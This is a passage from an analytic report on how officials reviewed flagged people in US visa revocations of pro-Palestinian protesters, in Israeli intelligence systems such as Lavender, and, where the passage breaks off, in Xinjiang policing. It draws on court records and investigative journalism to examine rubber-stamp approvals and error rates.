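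In January 2026, a court released trial exhibits that included internal memos recommending the deportation of five students and scholars. In nearly every case, the memos cited campus protests and public writings. These reasons don't necessarily explain how each person first came to officials' attention. A private website had already named most of the campus activists whom DHS analysts investigated. Neither the Axios report nor the memos show that AI chose any particular person.

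Five cases are too few to show what happened to everyone else. By late March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio estimated that he had revoked more than 300 visas. In August 2026 the State Department put the total at more than 175,000, but its reasons included crimes, fraud and breaking the terms of a visa, so the total doesn't show how many people lost a visa over a post. To judge how much the decisions depended on the software, outsiders would need to know how many accounts it scanned, how many it flagged and how many of those flags officials dismissed.

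It may make little difference to the official reading a file whether software or a website supplied the name, because if the file opens with "pro-Hamas," the official sees that label first either way. But software can put many more people at risk, because it can go through every account it can reach, while a website can list only people its authors have noticed.

In other well-documented cases, a post led directly to a revocation. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and published examples of what they had written. A few days later it said publicly that the social network Bluesky was "a great place to research visa revocations". This suggests that officials were browsing posts themselves rather than using a classifier, though the remark may have been just a taunt.

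### The case for screening, and what counts as a correct flag

The government argues that the posts are public, that an attack could kill many people, and that a consular officer often knows little about an applicant. A State Department spokesperson said, "A visa is a privilege, not a right," as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did the Federal Judge Rule on Trump's Deportation of Noncitizens*. A January 2025 executive order directs officials to vet foreigners "to the maximum degree possible". USCIS describes its vetting as a search for risks to national security and public safety.

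This is a good argument for looking for threats of violence, although the early pilots gave little evidence that officers would find many. It is a weaker defence of what officials now treat as a bad sign. The same executive order also concerns foreigners with "hostile attitudes" towards American culture, government or founding principles. According to the UAW complaint, which relies on a New York Times report, USCIS guidance on green cards issued in March 2026 tells officers to treat a history of promoting "anti-American views" as an overwhelmingly negative factor. The guidance gives "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" as an example of a post that should count against an applicant.

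Screening software appears more accurate when the rule it enforces is broader. Suppose it flags 10,000 posts, of which ten threaten violence and 6,000 criticise Israel or the United States in terms the guidance forbids. Its precision is 0.1% if the aim is to find threats, but at least 60% if the aim is to find forbidden views. A reviewer who confirms those 6,000 flags is following the broader rule correctly, so the share of flags that reviewers accept would rise, although the queue would contain the same ten threats.

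More time and a blind second reading wouldn't help the person who posted "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine", because the reviewer would read the post correctly and still count it against them. Their remaining protection is a challenge to the rule the reviewer is applying.

### The unions' lawsuit

The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the federal government in New York on October 16, 2025. They claim that it monitors visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes and threatens to punish people who express them, in violation of the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make decisions. As evidence of harm, the unions mostly cite members who deleted accounts, avoided protests or left union leadership posts, and people who decided not to join.

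The chilling effect on speech does not depend on whether the software works. A graduate student who believes that AI is reading every post will keep quiet even if the real system is two analysts searching by hand.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied the government's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the unions had the right to sue both for their own losses and on behalf of their members. He also found that immigration law did not bar the suit, because the unions were not contesting any individual's deportation (Clough, 2026, *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*). This mattered because two federal appeals courts had ruled in 2026 that detained activists must raise their claims through the deportation process, although a third let a similar challenge continue.

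In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026) writes that nobody should have to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. Femia wrote the piece for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions. The judge has not yet decided whether the program works as the unions describe or whether it forces people to make that choice.

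Two other rulings that year went against the government, and the unions' lawyers sent both to Judge Hellerstein. In August, a California judge held that officials could not revoke visas or deport lawful residents for speech that the Constitution protects. In July, a judge in Washington suspended a policy that told consular officers to look for applicants who had worked in content moderation or related fields. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) notes that the Washington judge thought the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint. Under the policy, officers could have refused someone a visa for having reviewed flagged posts at a social media company.

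By mid-November 2026, the unions had not won an order against the surveillance. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the unions can ask for the number of accounts scanned, the number of flags and the time officials spent on each flag.

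## How United States officials approved reports on student protesters in 2025

The unions suing in New York still don't know how officials treat each visa holder whose name comes up, but officials had to describe this under oath in a similar lawsuit in Massachusetts. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association filed that lawsuit, AAUP v. Rubio, in March 2025, arguing that the government was deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days at the trial that July.

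The case shows how officials treated a label that others had already attached to a student, and how each office relied on the one before it. It is not an example of automation bias, because most of the names came from a website that activists had compiled and there was no sign that software chose any of them.

The fullest account is AAUP's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which cites the transcripts and exhibits. It is one side's argument, so its claims need checking against other records. Young (2025) wrote in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* that there was "little dispute over the facts".

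### Five thousand names

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one on vetting foreigners and one on fighting antisemitism. In early March, leaders of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that normally pursues international criminal networks, told its Office of Intelligence to write reports on protesters. Peter Hatch, who ran that office, was also told to go through the Canary Mission website, though he couldn't remember who had told him.

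Canary Mission is an anonymous pro-Israel group that publishes profiles of people who, in its view, "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews". Its site listed more than 5,000 people and was the source of at least three quarters of the office's leads. The rest included names from Betar, another pro-Israel group, and lists that HSI's leaders passed on.

Hatch testified that he did not learn of the website until March and did not know how the group chose people. He also said that it was "not information that we would take as an authoritative source" (El-Bawab, 2025, *DHS investigated over 5,000 student protesters listed on doxxing website*, ABC News).

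Hatch moved analysts from counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other units into a "Tiger Team" under Roy Stanley, one of his unit chiefs. The team had about ten analysts, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*. Hatch had no deadline but understood that taking six months would be unacceptable. Ten analysts finishing in one month would have had about 19 minutes per name, including time to write the reports.

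The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, according to Young. To save time, Hatch had told it to skip US citizens, people who were neither students nor faculty, people it couldn't identify and people who had not attended a protest. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of strict reviewing than the same rate would be in a queue of flagged messages.

Some of these filters were useful. Citizens can't be deported, and checking identity keeps people from being mistaken for someone else, which had been a problem in the government's earlier social media pilots. But none of the filters tested whether Canary Mission's accusation was fair, so a false accusation against a foreign student who had protested would pass all of them.

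### What the analysts confirmed

The team wrote "reports of analysis", files of facts that might matter to an immigration decision. Hatch testified that analysts independently reviewed Canary Mission's claims, but under questioning he described a narrow review. If the site accused a student of writing an antisemitic article, the analysts confirmed that the student had written it but did not decide whether it was antisemitic. He said that they "don't do deliberations" and "don't present opinions".

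Separating the people who collect facts from those who judge them is reasonable and can keep an analyst's politics out of the file. But the file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, still contained Canary Mission's accusation of "anti-Israel activism". The only evidence Canary Mission gave was an opinion piece she had co-written in the student newspaper. It urged the university to take seriously student resolutions that called for, among other things, divestment from companies with ties to Israel. The analysts attached Canary Mission's whole profile of her to their report, along with the article, so later officials could read both.

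The court let the plaintiffs see the files of five people. Only the report on Yunseo Chung mentioned criminal charges. Chung, a Columbia University student who had lived in the United States since she was seven, faced charges of disorderly conduct, trespass and obstructing governmental administration after a protest at Barnard College. The report gave no outcome for the charges, but the analysts wrote it the day after the protest, when there was probably no outcome yet.

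Hatch read some of the reports himself before they left his office, which he did not normally do, but it is unclear how many. El-Bawab reported that Hatch said "maybe 20" on his first day of testimony. Young put the number at about 100, out of a total of 100 to 200, while AAUP cites Hatch's testimony the next day for about 200. Even if he read 200, that would not show that anyone tested the accusations, because Hatch said that this was not his office's job.

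### The division chief's signature

Each report then went to Andre Watson, the head of HSI's National Security Division, with an already drafted letter referring the person to the State Department. ICE lawyers had helped prepare the package. According to AAUP, Watson relied only on the report and checked that it was "complete", meaning that it was readable and contained what it was supposed to. He recalled making more than ten but fewer than 50 referrals by June 2025.

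The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which represents the plaintiffs and has published part of the transcript, reports that Watson paused and then answered "Yes" when asked whether he had referred every case he received under the new process. Judge Young described Watson's role more generously, saying that Watson and his team sent a letter if they determined that it was appropriate. But Young also found that Watson had signed the letters about Chung and another Columbia protester, Mahmoud Khalil, without writing them.

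Although Watson had a perfect acceptance rate, at least half of the reports had not led to a referral by June, even using the lowest estimate of reports and the highest of referrals. Some may still have been waiting. Hatch also discussed many reports with HSI's leaders before the reports went to Watson, so those leaders may have held some back, though their reasons are unclear.

The letters that Watson signed made stronger claims than the reports. In the reports, analysts quoted accusations and showed who had made them, with a link or a screenshot. The letter about Khalil promised a summary of his actions "that violate President Trump's executive orders on anti-Semitism". A reader at the State Department would reasonably think that someone at HSI had investigated and reached that conclusion.

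Watson testified that he did not determine whether a person's activities were antisemitic and did not know how HSI did so. When asked where one of the letters' assessments came from, he said he would "defer to the Report of Analysis". But Hatch had testified that the reports contained no judgments and that Watson's division was the first to make any.

The letters about Khalil and Chung both mentioned a Barnard protest where someone had distributed flyers written by Hamas. Young found no evidence that either of them had handed out any. In his quotations, one letter dates the protest to March 5 and the other to March 6, though both appear to describe the same library occupation. Checking that each package was complete and readable would not have caught this small discrepancy.

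### Nine clearances in about 24 hours

Watson's referrals went to John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs. The law let his bureau revoke visas at its own discretion, but deporting a permanent resident on foreign policy grounds required a decision by the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. If the case rested on speech or associations that would be lawful in the United States, Rubio had to determine personally that a compelling foreign policy interest was at stake.

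The dates below come from the trial exhibits, which the Knight First Amendment Institute has listed, and from the AAUP filing.

| Person | Position | Report | Referral letter | Memo recommending action | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | Permanent resident, recent Columbia graduate | March 6 | March 7 | March 8 | March 8 |
| Yunseo Chung | Permanent resident, Columbia undergraduate | March 6 | March 7 | March 8 | None, because a judge blocked it |
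| Badar Khan Suri | Exchange visa, Georgetown researcher | March 10 | March 14 | March 15 | March 17 |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | Permanent resident, Columbia undergraduate | March 12 | March 14 | March 15 | April 14 |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | Student visa, Tufts doctoral student | March 17 | March 21 | March 21 | March 25 |

Young dates Chung's referral letter to the evening of March 6, a day earlier than the exhibit list does.

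The approvals in Mahdawi's case are the best documented. Citing Armstrong's testimony, AAUP reports that his bureau reviewed the referral, wrote a memo, collected approvals from nine offices or individuals and got Rubio's signature, all in about 24 hours. The exhibits confirm the dates of the letter and the memo, but not the number of approvals. There was no obvious need to hurry, because agents did not arrest Mahdawi until a month later, when he came to an interview for US citizenship.

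A day is far longer than the 12 seconds that Gaggle's contractors described, but the dates don't show how long anyone spent reading. If the nine officials each examined a case independently and had a 30% chance of stopping a mistaken one, only about 4% of mistaken cases would get past all nine. But if they all assumed that HSI had already established the facts, the eight later approvals would add nothing to the first.

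The State Department appears to have made that assumption. The report on Khan Suri included a Twitter post in which someone else made claims about him. Rubio's decision cited HSI's assessment that Khan Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism" and, according to AAUP, expressly deferred to HSI's conclusion. HSI made that assessment in a letter signed by Watson, who testified that he did not make such judgments.

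Mahdawi's case shows what an independent check might have found. Canary Mission claimed that he had "called for Israel's destruction", pointing to a campus vigil in November 2023 where he led the chant "from the river to the sea, Palestine will be free". In his decision, Rubio also accused him of "calling for Israel's destruction". But just before the chant, Mahdawi had told the crowd that it meant a Palestine "free for Jews, for Christians, for Muslims". A Barnard professor who was there testified that when a man shouted an antisemitic message, Mahdawi asked him to leave.

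Armstrong thought the chant amounted to calling for the genocide of Israelis, so hearing the whole speech might not have changed his mind. But an official who had only the accusation could not weigh Mahdawi's explanation. The matching words show how little the accusation had changed after several rounds of approval, though they don't prove that Rubio's staff copied them from the website.

Armstrong recalled sending Rubio 15 to 20 memos about protesters and antisemitism. Rubio agreed with all but perhaps one, or at least 93% of them.

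### A reviewer who noticed the missing evidence

In Öztürk's case, someone at the State Department did check the evidence. In a passage quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the memo recommending that Armstrong revoke her visa acknowledged that ICE had not provided "any evidence showing that Ozturk has engaged in any antisemitic activity". It also said that ICE had no evidence that she had made public statements supporting a terrorist organisation.

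Armstrong approved the revocation the same day. He wrote "actions, not words" on the memo and later testified that her actions included protesting Tufts' relationship with Israel and associating with a student group the university had suspended. His message to ICE cited the article she had co-written. More time or a better-trained analyst would probably not have saved her visa, because the memo's author had already found the weakness in the case and still recommended revocation.

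Patrick Cunningham, an HSI official in Boston, then received an order from headquarters to find and arrest Öztürk. He read the article and saw nothing in it to suggest a crime. He sensibly asked an ICE lawyer whether the arrest was legal, but it was too late for him to question the decision behind it. Five agents in plain clothes, some of them masked, took her off the street in Somerville, Massachusetts, and ICE moved her to a detention centre in Louisiana.

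The people carrying out these decisions also knew their superiors were waiting for a result. On March 7, a day before Rubio decided that Khalil was deportable, HSI's New York office received orders to watch him. One of its senior agents learned that Rubio, the White House or both had an interest in the case. Starting surveillance before a likely decision makes it harder for an official to say no, though it may be ordinary preparation.

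### The government's account

Armstrong denied any policy of deporting people for their opinions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). The government said it was enforcing existing law. Hatch said his analysts used their normal methods and looked for violence, incitement, support for terrorist organisations and protesters who stopped other people from going about their business.

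Rubio told reporters that the government would take visas from students who joined movements that vandalised universities, harassed students or took over buildings. Armstrong said a single statement probably wouldn't decide a case. He also told the court that mistakes in this work could lead to another Boston bombing or September 11. Young acknowledged the pressure these officials were under.

That pressure explains why an official might prefer to approve a doubtful referral. The officials applying the rules also had little guidance on what the rules meant. Nobody defined "supporting terrorist organizations" for Hatch's office, and Armstrong had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He testified that he used his own understanding, which was that a person can't be against Israel without being against Jews. He thought that calling for an arms embargo on Israel could be grounds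 for deportation.

A rule that broad would make high acceptance rates unsurprising, as would the guidance on "anti-American views" in social media screening. The analysts had already removed everyone except foreign students and faculty who had protested, so nearly all the remaining reports would be correct under the rule. The approvals could reflect deference to an earlier office, agreement with a broad policy or both. Watson's testimony is good evidence of deference, but Armstrong's decision about Öztürk looks more like agreement with the policy.

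The government invoked a legal privilege to keep much of what officials discussed at White House meetings out of the trial, so it isn't clear how far their instructions went. Young counted between 12 and 20 of these meetings, mostly in March.

In late March, Rubio estimated that he had revoked more than 300 visas. When a reporter asked whether all of them were related to pro-Palestinian protests, he said there might be a few that were not. Watson had made fewer than 50 referrals by June, so if Rubio was right, officials must have found most of those people some other way. Consular officers working under the "Catch and Revoke" cable may have found some of them. The trial revealed much less about what anyone checked in the cases that Watson didn't refer.

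### The ruling, the remedy and the appeal

On September 30, 2025, Young ruled that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had deliberately acted together to chill the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. He found the evidence "clear and convincing", a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. In a passage AAUP quotes, he wrote that the secretaries intended "to target a few for speaking out" and so frighten others into silence. He made no finding about whether Canary Mission's profiles were true.

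Young issued his remedy on January 22, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Annotated Judgment* (2026). The judgment declared that the policy violated the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make decisions, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. It also included what Young called a "remedial sanction" to protect some of the associations' noncitizen members from retribution, quoted in GBH's *Boston judge warns Trump officials on changing plaintiffs' immigration status* (2026).

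Young had explained beforehand that, under this protection, the court would presume retaliation if the government changed a member's immigration status, and the government could overcome the presumption by showing an appropriate reason (Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot*). A complete and readable file would then no longer be enough, because an official would have to defend the reason for the decision in front of a judge. But the presumption covers only members of the two associations, and Young declined to issue a broad injunction.

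The government appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, and asked Young to suspend part of his order during the appeal. The associations also appealed. A hearing on the government's request was scheduled for February 26, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal* (2026). The associations filed their brief, AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026), on August 5. They want the appeals court to uphold the ruling and block the policy permanently, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*. The case was still being briefed that month.

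## Israeli intelligence ratings of Palestinian messages and 20-second approvals

The American officials handled at most a few hundred reports on student protesters. Israeli military intelligence intercepts the calls and texts of millions of Palestinians, far more than its staff could review, so it uses software to pick out what officers should look at. Most of the public evidence comes from intelligence staff who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, and the Guardian. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute important parts of their account.

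### A danger rating for each text

Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, developed a system called "noisy message". It collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one seems, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (August 2025).

Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the unit, pushed for much wider surveillance after a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. In a 2021 book, Sariel wrote that an attacker sometimes "doesn't even know a day before" that he will attack. In such cases no message mentions a plan, so software can only look for signs such as anger, which far more people express.

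Several sources told +972 Magazine that the surveillance had saved Israeli lives. One officer found it reassuring that the system would pick up someone saying, "I want to become a martyr." That message is worth reading, but an officer would need the rest of the conversation to tell whether the writer had a plan or was grieving a friend.

In an earlier investigation, in March 2025, the same outlets described other language models that the army already used in the West Bank. Two sources said these helped it find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that searches for people whose words suggest "troublemaking", according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The army has also used language models to predict who might throw stones during a raid.

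Other models transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew, so a commander who knows no Arabic can read intercepts without going through the unit's language centres. The commander can be misled by a translation error, as the police were when they arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning", or by a transcription error. If transcription, translation and classification were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, about one conversation in seven would contain an error.

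### Arrests by the hundred

Commanders choose suspects from a list for each town or village, and the lists keep growing as the army collects more data. One source told +972 Magazine that the army sometimes arrests people only because a division commander has asked for 100 arrests a month.

Gaggle's quota limited how long a reviewer could spend on each message. An arrest target fixes how many people reviewers must confirm, whatever the messages contain. If ten people in an area are planning attacks and a commander wants 100 arrests, then even with a perfect rating system the commander would have to detain 90 people who are not planning one, though some of them might have committed other offences.

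Intelligence sources said the accuracy of the models was not the most pressing issue in the West Bank, because a vague suspicion is often enough to put someone in administrative detention. The army can imprison detainees for six months, and extend that term, without charge or trial and on evidence it does not disclose. Without a trial, people outside the army may never learn that a rating was wrong.

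Sometimes the decision to arrest someone seems to come before the search for evidence. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the surveillance archive "is where they find the excuse". The officer meant the whole archive, not the danger ratings in particular. The officer added that "almost no one" in the occupied territories was "clean" any more.

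Someone who sends 20 texts a day sends 7,300 a year. If software wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000, that person will get about seven wrong flags in a year, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 1,500. Real mistakes would be spread less evenly, because some people joke and swear more than others. But an officer who starts with a name and searches a large enough archive will nearly always find something, and reading it carefully is unlikely to help if the officer has already decided on the arrest.

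The IDF did not answer the outlets' specific questions about these models. It said that any use of such tools goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### A chatbot trained on intercepts

The March 2025 investigation was mainly about a larger model, similar to the one behind ChatGPT, that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted conversations. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic. A person reading four words a second would need almost 800 years to read that much.

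Commercial models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects people speak on the phone, so everyday calls with no intelligence value were useful for training. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's leader, had described it in a public lecture, so the evidence that it exists doesn't come only from anonymous sources. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had started using it.

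The chatbot is meant to answer questions about particular people, such as whether two men have ever met. An officer can read a flagged message directly, but to check a chatbot's answer, the officer would first have to find the conversations behind it. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that such models produce answers that look like magic but often make no sense. An agency could reduce the risk by making the chatbot link every claim to a recording, although the officer would still have to play it.

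### Lavender

Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, rated people rather than messages, based partly on their communications. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the groups' armed wings. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as possible targets for air strikes.

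According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the training data included photos, phone information, communication patterns and social media connections. The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for often changing address and phone number.

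Changing phones often may be a reasonable warning sign in peacetime, but it is much weaker in a war, when civilians also lose their phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes. For example, with invented figures, if half of militants and 5% of civilians change phones often in peacetime, militants are ten times as likely to do so. If 80% of militants and 60% of civilians change phones or addresses often during a war, the sign is almost worthless. A system trained on peacetime behaviour would give civilians higher scores for having to flee, unless somebody adjusted it.

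About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without further investigation. Before that, intelligence staff had checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%, so Lavender would have wrongly marked between 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 people.

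The definition of a Hamas member is probably a bigger source of uncertainty. One source involved in training the software complained that its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. Another asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it, should count as a member. The staff who checked the sample presumably also knew that Lavender had marked everyone in it, and the annotation experiments suggest that this would have made them more likely to agree with its ratings.

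### What a check for men could catch

After the army approved the lists, officers checked only that a target was male before authorising the bombing of a suspected junior militant's home, Abraham's sources said. They assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer, quoted by Utrecht University, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choice, according to an excerpt of the investigation in Longreads (2024).

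The sources described several kinds of people whom Lavender marked by mistake. The last column below gives what an officer would probably have needed to know to spot each error.

| Person wrongly marked | Would the check catch it? | What the officer needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with a militant's old phone | Yes | Her sex |
| Militant's son or brother who now has his phone | No | Who uses the phone now |
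| Man with the same name and nickname as a militant | No | An address or identity number |
| Militant's male relative with similar contacts | No | What they talk about |
| Policeman or civil defence worker | No | His job |

If a tenth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, the check would have removed 370 of them and raised the precision of the list from 90% to about 91%. Every man on the list would have passed, so the check would have caught none of the wrongly marked men. The check didn't exclude children either. A source said that fighters were normally over 17 but that being over 17 was not a condition.

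The officer who described the 20 seconds said he did "dozens" of targets a day. Sixty targets would take 20 minutes, so his queue, unlike that of Gaggle's contractors, seems to have left him time to read. He may have spent most of the day on other steps, such as estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. Even with 37,000 names on the list, the army had some choice about how long each check took. Two hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have checked every name for ten minutes in about three days, or for an hour in less than three weeks. A good investigation might need longer than an hour, and the army might not have had 200 analysts to spare.

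Two of Abraham's sources defended relying on the list. One said that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in a war the army had to accept some mistakes and "live with it". But another source acknowledged that the army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. It therefore had less independent information about them than about senior commanders, even though it checked them less.

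The other defence concerned the reviewers' state of mind. The officer who described the 20-second approvals said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there had lost people on October 7, he said, and the machine worked without emotion. This is a serious argument, because an angry officer with ten minutes might confirm as many innocent people as a calm one with 20 seconds. But people still decided whom the machine learned from and how high a score had to be to flag someone, and they made those decisions in the same atmosphere.

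### When superiors want more names

On days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, according to Abraham. Ynetnews quotes one officer as saying, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets." When the army widened its definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender marked more policemen and civil defence workers.

Changing the threshold also undermines the 90% figure, which applies only to lists drawn up with the same threshold as the sample. If 30,000 names above the threshold are 90% correct, and lowering it adds 7,000 names of which only half are correct, the whole list is about 82% correct and around 6,500 people are wrongly marked instead of 3,000. An officer told that the machine was right nine times out of ten could not notice the change from a screen that showed a man's name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis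 by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Junior officers could also add names to a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a target entered his family home. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. A soldier who selected buildings from aerial footage told Breaking the Silence, an organisation that collects testimony from Israeli soldiers, that superiors had returned a list of buildings with the comment "That's not enough targets". The soldier didn't know whether there were civilians inside the buildings.

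Officers in a hierarchy like this have to explain a shortfall to a superior if they reject a name, but will probably never find out if they approve a wrong one. In earlier wars, the army checked after a strike whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time.

The mistakes also killed people whom Lavender had not marked. The sources said the army at first allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. One source said the target had sometimes left the house by the time the bomb fell.

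### The army's reply

The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives the IDF could attack. An IDF spokesman added that analysts must independently analyze each target. An intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve the target, according to UPI (2024). UPI found the distinction between a database and a target list unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas.

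In a longer statement that June, the IDF (2024) described Lavender as one of the tools it uses to process large amounts of data and pointed out that the media reports relied on unidentified sources. It later told the Washington Post that claims its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark". In the version of the story carried by the NZ Herald, it said, "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage."

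Combining sources could well improve accuracy. An analyst who can see in one place that a phone changed hands last month is less likely to confuse a militant with his brother. But this helps only if the analyst opens the record, and whether analysts do so is disputed. The second approval may add little if the commander sees just the name, the score and the intelligence officer's approval, which may confirm only that the target is a man.

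### Whether both accounts can be true

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that the IDF's account and those of the anonymous officers can mostly be reconciled. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the IDF describes what its tools are for and how its procedures should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics who defend the process, describe a later stage in which more senior intelligence officers and lawyers study the recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject them.

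Abraham's sources said the army had given them permission to adopt the lists, not just that tired officers ignored the rules. Elliott's explanation leaves this out. If the sources are right, the requirement for independent analysis did not apply in practice to junior suspects, and the IDF's description of its procedures was wrong for that period.

Elliott also cites the speed of the bombing. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that ten military lawyers were on duty to review them, and doubts that they could have done it properly. But by his figures, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, roughly 50 times as long as 20 seconds. According to Abraham, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists only after those 100 hours, so the early pace is weak evidence of how officers later handled the lists.

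Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article that Elliott had built an accusation of war crimes on hearsay. He wrote that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because commanders learn to apply the law themselves. Cox had taken part in thousands of these reviews during the slower war in Afghanistan, and said that his concerns had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. His experience supports his point that lawyers can train commanders to spot problems, but it also shows that a careful reviewer can find problems in a file.

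Cox is right that readers can't assess the anonymous officers' reliability. Meyer noted in Fortune that the magazine could not verify their accounts either. They had reasons to hide their names, and some may have had grievances. But there were six of them, two defended the system, and the Washington Post's sources separately described the scoring. The IDF confirms that the database exists. The evidence for a scoring system that drew on people's communications is therefore strong. The 20-second figure is less certain, particularly as typical of all officers, because it comes from the people who did the checking and not from records.

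Human Rights Watch (2024) calls Lavender's ratings "problematic and risky". Its review of the Israeli army's digital tools also drew on material that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. Logs of the approvals would be better evidence, because they could show how long officers kept each record open, whether they looked at the underlying intelligence and how many names they rejected. In the army's own sample, one name in ten was wrong, so officers who were really checking 37,000 names should have rejected several thousand.

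### Microsoft withdraws some services

The August 2025 investigation was mostly about Unit 8200's storage of recordings of millions of Palestinian calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three of them said the archive had helped the army plan air strikes in Gaza and had often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Microsoft said it had not known that its products were storing civilians' calls, and the IDF denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

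On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some Israeli military subscriptions and services. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups then published a letter urging the company to suspend any business that contributes to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes.

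Microsoft's decision may have made it harder for the army to store everyone's calls. It probably affected the rating of texts less, because Unit 8200 seems to have developed "noisy message" before it moved the recordings to Azure.

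## Police responses to automated alerts in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, a police system sent officials out to question the people it flagged, often at home. Because these officials could ask a man why his phone was off, they had a much better chance of catching a mistake than the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names on a screen. But leaked figures from 2017 suggest that they cleared very few of the people they checked.

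### What sets off an alert

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, identity cards, petrol stations, electricity meters and home visits. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. The most detailed account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers could read many of the app's forms and its code but did not log in, so they learned which tasks the app assigned to officials, but not how officials responded.

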